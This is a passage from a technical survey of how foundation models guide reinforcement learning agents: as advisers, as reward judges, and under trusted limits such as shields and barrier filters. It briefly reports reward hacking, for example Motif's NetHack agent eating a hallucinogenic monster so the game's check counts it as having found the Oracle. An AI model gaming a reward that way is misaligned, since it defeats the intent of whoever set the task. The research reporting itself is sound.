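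loss = 1 − (a · ã) / (‖a‖ ‖ã‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. The loss is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If the VLA suggests moving 10 mm left and the controller moves 2 mm left, the squared distance is 64 but the directional loss is 0. The controller can therefore learn from reward how far to move, and a suggestion of the wrong size does no harm, though one in the wrong direction still does. The system applies this loss separately to the gripper's movement and its rotation, and leaves the opening and closing of the gripper to PPO.

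The number of queries per round falls as the reward improves:

queries = max(minimum, maximum · e^(−κg))

Here g is the recent gain in reward and κ sets how quickly the number of queries falls as g rises. If the maximum is 20 and κ is 0.5, the system makes 20 queries while the agent is stuck and 7 once the gain reaches 2. The weight of the directional loss follows the same schedule. When the reward has risen steadily over recent rounds and the gain exceeds 3, the system switches the VLA off permanently. Moroncelli and colleagues chose 3 because the gain in stuck runs tended to stay around 2, and they warn that this simple rule may be brittle in tasks with more randomness.

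They describe six simulated tasks: lifting a cube, picking and placing it, standing a peg upright, inserting a peg, poking a cube and pushing one. To make learning harder, they replaced detailed rewards with cruder ones, such as a reward only for picking the object up. The baselines were PPO alone and a version of VLAJS that used squared distance instead of the directional loss. The success rates below are averages over six runs, measured at a fixed point in training for each task, between 1.9 and 37.7 million steps. They cover nine variants of five of the six tasks, with no figure for peg insertion.

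| Task variant | PPO alone | VLAJS with squared distance | VLAJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube, v1 | 89% | 59% | 92% |
| Lift cube, v2 | 0% | 1% | 95% |
| Pick and place, v1 | 45% | 87% | 39% |
| Pick and place, v2 | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Peg upright, v1 | 85% | 1% | 80% |
| Peg upright, v2 | 17% | 0% | 92% |
| Peg upright, v3 | 13% | 19% | 63% |
| Poke cube, v2 | 10% | 75% | 81% |
| Push cube, v2 | 49% | 76% | 94% |
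| Average | 34% | 35% | 78% |

The average gain is large, and Moroncelli and colleagues report that VLAJS more than halved the number of interactions needed on several tasks. The two versions of VLAJS used the same queries and the same switch-off, so the gap between their results is evidence for copying only the direction. But the paper's claim that VLAJS "consistently" beats the baselines is too strong, since it did worse than both on the first pick-and-place variant and worse than PPO on the first peg variant. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 100% on the second pick-and-place variant.

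Comparing methods at one moment also favours whichever learns faster. On the second cube-lifting variant, PPO was at 0% when VLAJS was at 95%. Averaged over all of training, however, PPO's success rate was 60% and VLAJS's was 89%, so PPO must have learned the task later, and guidance mainly saved time. On the second pick-and-place variant, PPO never began to learn the task.

In a separate experiment, the team made four tasks ten times longer and kept up occasional advice throughout training, using the squared distance. PPO alone scored 0%. The agent scored 8% with an adviser that succeeds about 10% of the time, and 40% with one that succeeds 40% of the time. Moroncelli and colleagues found that the adviser's success rate wasn't critical for VLAJS itself, but it mattered a lot in this experiment.

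They also moved the trained controllers to a real robot arm without further training and ran 20 trials per task. The controllers lifted objects in 70% of trials, picked and placed them in 80%, and reoriented a peg in 20%. The VLA alone succeeded in 47% of lifting trials and 40% of pick-and-place trials. The 47% figure probably comes from a different number of trials, since no result out of 20 equals 47%. The VLA also failed when a human hand entered the scene, while the controller kept working. Some of the controller's advantage may come from a separate vision program that supplied it with object positions.

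VLAJS reduces the practice an agent needs but requires more computing. The large model takes up graphics memory and slows each round of training, and it often needs compute-intensive fine-tuning before its advice is useful. If the agent can easily get more practice in simulation, PPO alone may still be the better choice on tasks that it can learn.

### States the agent never visits

Reward can only correct behavior that the agent tries. Early guidance influences which states the agent visits, so an adviser that leads the agent to a decent solution may keep it from ever finding a better one. By shaping the agent's experience, the adviser could impose the same ceiling that Silver and Sutton attribute to human data, even if every reward came from the environment. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that the final policy can inherit the guide's biases.

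Bonetta and colleagues show that guidance can improve or worsen what an agent finds. Their agent follows the adviser's suggestion when it is uncertain and also learns to copy it. With a perfect rule-based adviser in place of the VLM, the agent came close to perfect scores on three tasks within five million steps, while PPO alone stayed near zero. On LavaGap, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must get past lava, PPO alone scored 0.945 out of 1. Advice from the VLM Qwen lowered the score to 0.69. Advice from another VLM, Gemma, lowered it to zero, as did random advice.

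Supporters of temporary guidance reply that the advice fades while exploration continues. Jump-starting ends with h at zero and VLAJS ends with the VLA switched off, and in both cases the agent keeps trying variations of what it has learned. Agents do surpass their advisers this way. In CardMaze, a game that requires five correct card matches in a row, Qwen never succeeded alone, but the agent it advised reached a perfect score. Moroncelli and colleagues also saw performance keep rising in many runs after the VLA was switched off.

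This reply works well for improvements close to what the agent already does, but less well when a better solution begins with several unfamiliar moves. An agent that takes a random action one time in ten, as in the key-and-door example, makes three particular unfamiliar moves in a row about once in 216,000 tries. Switching off the adviser stops it from pulling the agent back, but doesn't improve those odds.

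How much this matters depends on what the agent would have found alone. A decent solution with some blind spots is still a clear gain if the agent would otherwise have found nothing. But when the agent can learn without help, as on LavaGap, advice has little to add and can do serious damage. Bonetta and colleagues say that nobody should use a misleading teacher, but their results show how hard it can be to identify one. In EZPoints, an arithmetic card game, Gemma played much worse than Qwen, yet the agent that learned from Gemma reached a perfect score and the one that learned from Qwen scored zero.

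## The view that the model should judge success rather than act

In both views so far, the foundation model supplies actions, so it has to know something about how to do the task. In a third view, it only judges how well the agent has done. The agent chooses all its own actions and learns from these judgements by reinforcement learning.

The argument for this view is that recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. Most people can tell whether a shirt is well folded, but few could program a robot to fold it. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method based on this principle, and its opening example also involves a locked door. An agent that finds a key for the first time has no information about its use, but text on the web makes it clear that keys open doors. A language model trained on that text can rate "the agent has the key" as progress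 even if it can't identify which action picks up a key.

The benefit of such a judge depends on what it rates. In the key-and-door task, a judge that only recognises an open door gives the agent the same reward it already had, and a random agent still needs about 60 million attempts to get it. If the judge also rewards picking up the key, which happens after five of the ten choices, the agent needs about 7,800 attempts (6⁵) to get the key. It then needs about 7,800 more to open the door, if one success is enough to learn how to get the key.

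The extra reward can steer the agent toward a worse route. If the room also had an unlocked door, the agent might still fetch the key, because the judge rewards that step. Silver and Sutton's objection to experts who score plans in advance applies here too, since a judge of progress relies on its own assumptions about the right route. A judge of final results leaves the agent free to find a better route but gives it much less help.

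### Four ways to get a reward from a model

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, sort the existing methods into four groups.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a VLM whether the task is done | Images or video of the attempt, and the instruction | Yes or no, or a grade | A query to a large model for every attempt |
| Compare embeddings | An image and a description of the goal | A similarity score, often converted to 0 or 1 | A pass through an image encoder for every image |
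| Collect preferences | Pairs of observations and a goal | A small reward model | A large batch of queries, usually before training |
| Write reward code | A task description and usually the environment's source code | A program that computes the reward | A training run for every version of the program |

The simplest way to judge success is to ask a VLM. Gumbsch and colleagues show the model the instruction and frames from an attempt, and ask for a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. They query it only once per attempt to save computation, so the agent gets no information about which part went well.

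The wording of the instruction matters a lot. In a task where a robot has to put a can in the right place, the VLM marked 26% of unfinished clips as successes, often because the robot had already picked up the can. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second VLM rewrite the instruction repeatedly and test each version on three demonstrations. With the final version, the first VLM rewarded none of the unfinished clips from those demonstrations, but it missed 31% of the real successes. They accepted the missed successes because an agent can learn to exploit false positives.

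The second method uses a model such as CLIP, which turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training makes the embeddings of a matching image and caption point in similar directions. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the goal l with the other goals l′ that the agent could have reached:

p = exp(f(o) · g(l) / τ) / Σ exp(f(o) · g(l′) / τ)

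Here f(o) is the embedding of the image, g(l) is the embedding of the goal's description, and a smaller τ makes small differences in similarity affect p more. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "an open door", 0.25 to "a closed door" and 0.20 to "a key on the floor". With τ at 0.02, p for the open door is 92%, so a threshold of 90% would give the agent a reward of 1.

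Baumli and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone. The agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, and opened apps on a simulated Android phone. True success rose along with the judge's reward, though a gap remained because the judge made mistakes. Within its training budget, the team saw no reward hacking, where true success falls while the judge's reward keeps rising. That is encouraging, but more training might have given a different result.

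Increasing the model's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters also made it more accurate at judging recorded attempts, and the agents trained with it earned higher true returns. Descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe images.

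### Motif: fitting a reward to preferences

The third method asks the model which of two observations is better, and then fits a reward to its choices. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

The reward r is a small neural network, and training adjusts it until these probabilities match the choices. If "The door opens" has a reward of 2 and "You bump into a wall" has a reward of 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that the model prefers the first. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 7 and 5 would give the same result. If the model has no preference, training pulls the two rewards together.

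Motif used this method in NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map every time. The game displays a short message on 10 to 20% of screens. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues collected these messages from an existing agent's games and had Llama 2, an LLM with 70 billion parameters, compare them in pairs. Llama 2 had no access to the map or the list of actions, and once the reward model was ready, training no longer required the LLM.

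They made two changes to the fitted reward before giving it to the agent. They set rewards below a threshold to zero, to remove noise from Llama 2's mistakes. They also divided the reward for each message by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first, so the agent gains little by making the same message appear again.

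An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both rewards did better still. The agent trained on the score rushed down to dangerous levels too early, while Motif's agent fought more monsters and lived longer. Motif also made progress on tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, where the other agents never succeeded. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents, as larger versions of CLIP did for Baumli and colleagues.

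In the best-known result, Motif's combined reward led to about 30% success at finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, but the agent almost never left the first level. It ate a hallucinogenic monster, which made other monsters look like the Oracle, and the game's own check counted this as success. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never discovered the trick. When Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues reworded the prompt slightly, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. So a judge with sensible preferences can still lead an agent to a flaw in another part of its reward.

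Motif needs an environment that describes events in text. Gumbsch and colleagues note that later methods remove this requirement by having a VLM compare images.

### Eureka: having a model write the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had an LLM write the reward as a program. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and wrote 16 reward functions in Python. Each was typically a sum of parts, such as a bonus for turning an object the right way and a penalty for spinning it too fast.

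Eureka trains a policy with each program that runs without errors. It then scores each policy with a fitness function, a measure of success that comes with the task. It sends the best program back to GPT-4, along with its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times for each task, so one task could take up to 400 training runs.

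Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of them. That figure appears to include ties, because their detailed results describe Eureka as equal to or better than the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, which also comes to 83%. Eureka's rewards also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the researchers describe as a first.

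*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a run on DoorKey, the MiniGrid task behind the key-and-door example. The LLM's first program gave the agent a bonus for every step on which it held the key, so the agent had a reason not to finish. It succeeded 29% of the time. Removing that bonus helped raise success to 67%, and larger bonuses for milestones and exploration brought it to 99%.

Once the program exists, running it takes almost no compute. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) counts this as a major advantage, because training needs no repeated calls to an LLM. Searching for the program is much more demanding. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that thousands of training updates follow each round of LLM calls, which is feasible in a fast simulator but much harder on a real robot.

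Eureka fits the third view only partly, because GPT-4 doesn't decide whether the agent succeeded. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka relies on an existing fitness function and can't define good performance itself. *RDA* (2026) describes a successor in which a VLM examines images of the attempts, diagnoses failures and assesses which parts of the task are complete.

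Other successors change the search. *R²E* (2026) divides the work among several LLM roles and describes an earlier system, RF-Agent, that explores a tree of possible reward programs. *MLREF* (2026) reuses pieces of earlier programs. Researchers also still run Eureka's basic loop with newer models. For example, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra in a baseline with only two rounds of two programs each.

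Much of the added complexity may not help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods with equal amounts of policy training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but the others performed much alike. The paper then tested 30 design choices and found a clear benefit from only four, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback given to the LLM.

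### Acting and judging compared

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared models as actors with models as judges in four settings: web page tasks (MiniWob-Hard), the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm (MetaWorld). The actor was GPT-4o, with worked examples in its prompt and several rounds of self-criticism. The judges were smaller, open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. They supplied the only reward for a separate agent that learned by trial and error.

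The agents trained on preferences did far better than GPT-4o in Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. GPT-4o matched them only on the web tasks, where the actions are close to ordinary language. On average, the agents trained on preferences scored 90 out of 100, about as well as those trained on rewards designed by people, which scored 86. The MetaWorld part of that comparison used a fine-tuned judge.

Of the four ways to get a reward, only preferences worked in every setting. Asking directly for a score was nearly as good on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and embeddings did worst overall. Reward code needed extra help. In MetaWorld, code that GPT-4o wrote for camera images led to 0% success without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% with one. Preferences from PaliGemma led to 72% success without a demonstration.

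Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues then investigated why GPT-4o acted so badly. They asked an LLM to distinguish the true next observation from a random one, and to distinguish the action that caused a change from a random action. It did poorly at both, which suggests it didn't understand how actions affect these environments. An agent learning from a judge can acquire that knowledge through practice. In DoorKey, for example, the fitted reward picked out the moments when the agent took the key and opened the door, and the agent learned the task in a fraction of the steps it needed with the ordinary reward.

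The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the agent with a judge had practised and GPT-4o hadn't. A further experiment trained an LLM to act. After a million samples, it succeeded 9% of the time with reinforcement learning alone and 87% of the time when it imitated expert data. The agent with a judge reached 72%, but it used about 350 times less computation than imitation and needed no expert data. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well be better actors, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest.

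Neither approach works well when the model doesn't understand the environment. On sweep-into, a MetaWorld task, PaliGemma's preferences led to only 15% success, and the model also predicted captions for images of the task poorly. Fine-tuning it on about 100 captioned images improved the results considerably. In another test, Wordle's colours were given new meanings, and the LLM's preferences stopped matching good play until the prompt included the new rules.

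The team also extended Motif by asking the LLM to compare sequences of observations and penalise repetition, instead of dividing rewards by N³. This worked as well as counting, but only if the LLM kept judging new experience throughout training and the reward model could take earlier observations into account. Otherwise performance collapsed. Preferences therefore lose some of their cost advantage when the agent's behaviour changes too much for one early batch of judgements to cover.

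### RoboReward: a judge trained on robot videos

Physical Intelligence's robots learned from a person who marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tried to replace that person with a VLM. Their model takes a video of the whole attempt and grades the result from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades because, in simulation, agents learned more slowly from a model trained to output only success or failure.

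A judge needs to learn from failures, but large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. They fine-tuned two VLMs on about 45,000 graded examples. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

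The error is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grade and the correct one. On 2,831 examples checked by people, the larger model, RoboReward 8B, had an error of 0.665, the lowest of 22 VLMs. GPT-5 mini scored 0.691, GPT-5 0.811 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.851. For comparison, a judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common. Accuracy varied a lot between robots, and on videos of one two-armed robot RoboReward 8B was off by an average of 1.39 grades.

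Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real robot arm on two tasks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, had an error of 0.906 on the benchmark.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between RoboReward and a person on the drawer task is only two trials. The ranking matches the team's simulations, in which more accurate judges produced more successful agents (correlation 0.83). These results are good evidence that a fairly small judge can replace much of the human labelling on simple tasks.

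RoboReward may not transfer to other settings. When Gumbsch and colleagues used it to train agents on four simulated MetaWorld tasks, the agents essentially never succeeded, while agents trained with the true reward peaked at 60 to 80% success. This may be because RoboReward learned from videos of real robots. Newer judges include the one in *Large Reward Models* (2026) and Robometer, which learns from comparisons between attempts.

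### Success that is hard to see

The case for having the model judge success depends on success being visible. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on MetaWorld's tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involve caring for a patient and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot.

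Two raters from the same team are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. A video can show a robot scratching a patient's arm without showing how hard it presses, and the speed of a robot with a strange gait is difficult to estimate. The paper predicts that VLMs will struggle with the same cases, and proposes giving them measurements such as speed along with the video. Someone would then have to know in advance which measurements matter for each task, which would bring back some of the manual work of designing a reward.

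## The view that the model's advice should be bounded by something trusted

A VLM that can't see how hard a robot presses may approve an attempt that hurts a patient, and the agent will then learn to press that hard again. Some researchers therefore plan for the model to be wrong sometimes, and let the agent take any advice as long as something trusted limits the harm. This might be a fallback controller with a known guarantee, or a shield that blocks any action that could take the agent outside a set of states proved safe.

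Roboticists already put trusted limits on other learned controllers. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that engineers rarely trust such controllers unconditionally when safety is at stake. A safeguard that intervenes before an action happens works the same way however the controller was trained. It can also be much simpler than the adviser, because keeping a robot arm away from a person takes far less knowledge than making coffee.

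### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists can measure how well an agent uses advice it can't trust. They divide the agent's cost by the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future, and take the worst value of this ratio over all the problems the agent might face. This worst-case ratio is called consistency when the advice is good and robustness when the advice may be arbitrarily bad. Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

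Suppose a trusted fallback never costs more than 1.5 times the optimum, while an adviser costs 1.1 times the optimum when its advice is good and 10 times when it is bad. The agent could always use the same one, or toss a coin before each episode to choose between them.

| Rule | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Toss a coin | 1.3 | 5.75 |
| Always follow the adviser | 1.1 | 10 |

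The coin toss gives the agent half of the adviser's benefit and half of its harm, and the harm is much larger. If the agent follows the adviser in a fraction w of episodes, its cost is 1.5 − 0.4w with good advice and 1.5 + 8.5w with bad advice. To keep its worst-case cost at 2, the agent could follow the adviser in only 6% of episodes, and good advice would then lower its cost from 1.5 to 1.48.

A fixed mix isn't the best choice on average either. If the fallback costs exactly 1.5, the agent does best to ignore the adviser completely when the advice is bad in more than about 4.5% of episodes, and to follow it every time when bad advice is rarer than that.

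An agent can do much better by adjusting its trust with experience. Suppose the adviser is either good in every episode or bad in every episode, and the agent drops it permanently after one bad episode. Over 100 episodes, the average cost is 1.1 with a good adviser and 1.585 with a bad one. Over 1,000 episodes, the average cost with a bad adviser falls to 1.51, almost the same as with the fallback alone.

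This only works if the agent can recognise a bad episode. It observes its cost but doesn't know the lowest cost possible, so a high cost could just mean that the task was hard. The first bad episode must also do no lasting damage, which is a poor assumption for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

In *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints*, Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues (2024) worked out how much performance is lost by combining an adviser's schedule with a robust algorithm's schedule in fixed proportions. A computing job has to finish before a deadline, and the carbon emissions from electricity vary from hour to hour. The adviser proposes one schedule, and the robust algorithm proposes another without knowing future emissions.

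Suppose the dirtiest hours emit ten times as much as the cleanest and the job can stop and restart without penalty. By the paper's formulas, the robust algorithm alone emits at most 2.55 times the minimum. An even mix of the two schedules has a consistency of 1.78 and a robustness of 6.28, while CLIP, the paper's algorithm, has the same consistency and a robustness of 3.5. At each step, CLIP makes the most robust choice that keeps its total emissions within a set multiple of the adviser's, even if the remaining hours turn out badly.

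Lechowicz and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on CLIP's combination of the two numbers. To match perfect advice exactly, an agent must accept a worst case of 10 in this example, as bad as running the whole job in the dirtiest hours. They prove a similar limit for jobs that can move between data centres in *Learning-Augmented Competitive Algorithms for Spatiotemporal Online Allocation with Deadline Constraints* (2024). In these problems, a better way of combining the two schedules reduces the performance lost to caution but can't eliminate that loss.

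### PROP: staying near the fallback

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) takes up the same question for Markov decision processes. At every step, its algorithm, PROP, gets one action from the adviser and one from a trusted fallback. It then takes the action closest to the adviser's that lies within a distance R of the fallback's. R sets how much the agent trusts the adviser, from copying the fallback when R is zero to copying the adviser when R is large enough.

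In the simpler version, the agent receives only the adviser's action, and R is a fixed fraction λ of the gap between the two suggestions. The result is

a = b + λ · (ã − b)

where b is the fallback's action and ã is the adviser's. If the fallback would move a robot arm 2 mm, the adviser suggests 10 mm and λ is 0.25, the arm moves 4 mm.

Li and colleagues prove bounds of this form:

consistency ≤ 1 + k₁ · (1 − λ) · D

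robustness ≤ F + k₂ · λ · D

Here F is the fallback's worst-case ratio (1.5 in the example), D is the size of the largest possible action, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the task. Raising λ improves the first bound and worsens the second. A fixed λ also keeps reducing performance however long the agent runs, because the agent deviates from the better of the two policies at every step.

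Li and colleagues prove that no choice of λ avoids the trade-off in this version of PROP. The proof doesn't cover every rule that receives only actions from the adviser, and they list more general rules as future work. A rule that adjusted λ based on observed costs might do better.

The second version also uses the adviser's Q-values, which here predict the total cost still to come. Such predictions let the agent check the adviser against events. After each step it computes a surprise:

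δ = cost just paid + cost now predicted − cost predicted before the step

Suppose the adviser predicted a remaining cost of 50 and the step cost 2. If the adviser now predicts 48, δ is zero. If it now predicts 60, δ is 12, because things have turned out 12 worse than it predicted. PROP adds up these surprises and reduces the budget accordingly:

R = ‖ã − b‖ − k · (sum of all δ so far), or zero if this is negative

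If the suggestions are 8 mm apart, the total surprise is 12 and k is 0.5, then R is 2 mm and the arm again moves 4 mm. If the total is 16 or more, the agent follows the fallback. Steps that go better than predicted lower the total and restore trust.

This distinguishes bad advice from a hard task, because only costs that the adviser didn't predict reduce the budget. Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable k, this version has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of F plus a term that vanishes as the task gets longer. In the example, the agent's cost would approach the optimum if the Q-values were accurate and at most 1.5 times the optimum if they weren't.

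In one test of PROP, a simulated robot had to follow a rose-shaped path without knowing where the path went next. The fallback was a standard linear controller, and the adviser was a small reinforcement learning agent that never learned the task by itself. PROP earned the most reward at intermediate values of the parameter that sets k, when both components influenced its actions. In another test, the disturbances reversed direction after 700 of 1,000 episodes, and PROP recovered quickly. Each result comes from only five runs.

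### Whether a foundation model meets the conditions

PROP's guarantees depend on conditions that a foundation model and its tasks may not meet. One is that costs are Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes the cost by at most a proportionate amount. This is reasonable for a robot that strays slightly from a path, but not for one moving a cup at the edge of a table, where one more millimetre makes the cup fall.

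Blending two sensible actions can produce a bad one. If the adviser would steer left of an obstacle and the fallback would steer right, the action halfway between them leads straight into it.

Many agents choose from a list of actions, with nothing halfway between "turn left" and "pick up". For these agents, Li and colleagues blend probabilities, so λ becomes the chance of following the adviser at each step. The agent therefore sometimes takes the adviser's worst action in full.

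A further condition is that the fallback recovers from disturbances. If the agent starts from two slightly different situations and the fallback takes over, the effect of the difference has to fade:

distance after t steps ≤ s(t) · initial distance, where s(0) + s(1) + s(2) + … ≤ C

If the distance halves at each step, an initial error of 10 mm adds up to at most 20 mm over the whole run, so one piece of bad advice has a limited effect. But no fallback can rescue an agent that has fallen through the ice, or restore a file that a language agent has deleted without a backup.

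The better of PROP's two guarantees also needs Q-values, and an LLM doesn't supply reliable ones. It could be asked to estimate the remaining cost at every step, but pretraining on text doesn't make its estimates consistent with each other or with the costs that follow. PROP would also need an estimate for the blended action, which the LLM never suggested. The robustness guarantee holds for any error in the Q-values, as long as they change smoothly with the action. Poor estimates therefore shouldn't expose the agent to much harm, though they could make it abandon good advice.

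The value functions in Recap and RL Token come closer to what PROP needs. But they learned to predict success from the robot's own attempts, so they become useful only after some of the practice that advice was supposed to save. Without them, a designer who has only a foundation model's actions must fall back on a fixed λ or some other sign of trouble, such as the model's stated confidence.

### Shields and the states beyond the next step

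PROP limits the total damage from bad advice but doesn't rule out any particular disaster, whereas a shield does rule some out. The designer first needs a model of the environment that lists every state an action could lead to. A program then computes the safe set, which contains the states from which the agent can avoid harm indefinitely. At each step, the shield checks every state the suggested action could lead to and blocks the action if any of them is outside the safe set.

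For example, an agent might move along a row of six icy cells with a hole at cell 6. "Left" moves the agent one cell, "stay" keeps it in place, and "right" moves it one cell or, if it slips, two. Cell 5 slopes so steeply that an agent there slides into the hole whichever action it takes.

To find the safe set, the program starts with every cell that isn't a hole. It removes any cell where no action is certain to keep the agent inside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it removes cell 5 and then stops, because an agent on any of cells 1 to 4 can stay where it is. A simpler check, which only tests whether the next move could reach the hole, gives a different answer at cell 3.

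| Cell | Where "right" may lead | Check for the hole only | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | Blocked | Blocked |

The shield protects the agent from any adviser, however bad, because it relies on the model of the ice and not on the adviser's reasons. If that model is wrong and the agent can actually slip three cells, "right" from cell 2 may carry it to cell 5, and the shield will allow the move. A shield also doesn't help the agent finish the task, since an agent that never leaves cell 1 is safe.

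*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) compares related designs by how they handle an unsafe action. A shield rejects or replaces the action, a safety filter changes it as little as possible, and run-time assurance switches to a trusted backup controller. The paper warns that their guarantees depend on assumptions about the state, the model of the environment and the program that computes the correction. It adds that stopping safely takes more than cancelling the current action. A robot arm can usually freeze safely, for instance, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall over.

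The term "supervisor" can be misleading here. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* observes that in work on foundation models it often means a second model that criticises the first, rather than a certified controller. Such a critic may catch mistakes, but its advice is also unverified.

### AEGIS: a filter around a robot model

A robot arm moves through continuous space, so a program can't list its states like cells in a row. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as a fast and minimally invasive way to enforce safety. The function h is zero or more in every safe state, for example the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. A filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

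choose the action u closest to the VLA's action, such that h changes at a rate of at least −α(h)

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put such a filter around the VLA π0.5 and named the system AEGIS. They set α(h) to 10h, so a gripper may approach an obstacle at up to 50 cm a second from 5 cm away, at up to 10 cm a second from 1 cm away, and not at all at zero distance. If the VLA's action already meets this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

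The filter needs the obstacle's location. AEGIS uses a VLM to identify the one object most likely to get in the way and another model to find that object in the camera image. It then locates the object with depth cameras, drops the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper.

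The tests of AEGIS covered 1,600 simulated episodes, with objects placed near the target or directly in the robot's path. In one set, the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, and in the other it could do both.

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision, no rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Episodes without a collision, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, no rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
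| Tasks completed, with rotation | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter adds only about a third of a millisecond to each step, and it often helps the robot finish, because knocking things over may hide or displace the object it needs. But with rotation, almost a third of the episodes still include a collision, despite the proof. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these to perception errors, such as the VLM naming the wrong object or an ellipsoid being too small. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm may hit something. AEGIS's safeguard therefore relies on an unverified foundation model, and the proof applies only once that model has named the right obstacle.

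The filter can also cause failures, because it sometimes pushes the robot into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the VLA behaves erratically. On the longest tasks, with rotation allowed, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

One response is to train the VLA on the filter's corrections. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that lets the VLA act freely during data collection and records how a barrier function would have changed its actions. The VLA learns from those records and later runs without a filter. This may well make the VLA safer, but it gives up the guarantee, because nothing blocks an unsafe action that the VLA hasn't learned to avoid.

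### Actions that are safe but lead nowhere

A run-time check can reduce harm simply by stopping the robot from finishing its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a safe dead end if it breaks no rule now but leaves the VLA with no chance of completing the task safely. An ideal check would therefore weigh each action by what could follow it. In its simplest form, their ideal score is

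score = P(action | what the VLA has seen) × P(safe completion | action)

If the VLA gives an action a probability of 0.7 but that action leads to safe completion only 10% of the time, its score is 0.07. An action with a probability of 0.3 and a 60% chance of safe completion scores 0.18, so it is preferred. The chance of safe completion depends on the VLA's later actions, so the same action may prevent safe completion with one VLA but not with another.

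Nobody can compute that factor exactly while a robot is running, so the team's method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute based on recent events. It normally accepts the VLA's action, but if that action repeats a move that has just failed or led to a collision, VICS-G scores up to a dozen alternatives. The team compared VICS-G with RCD, which checks only the predicted safety of the next action. The tests used simulated homes and two versions of the VLA, one with extra safety training. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the average safety cost per episode.

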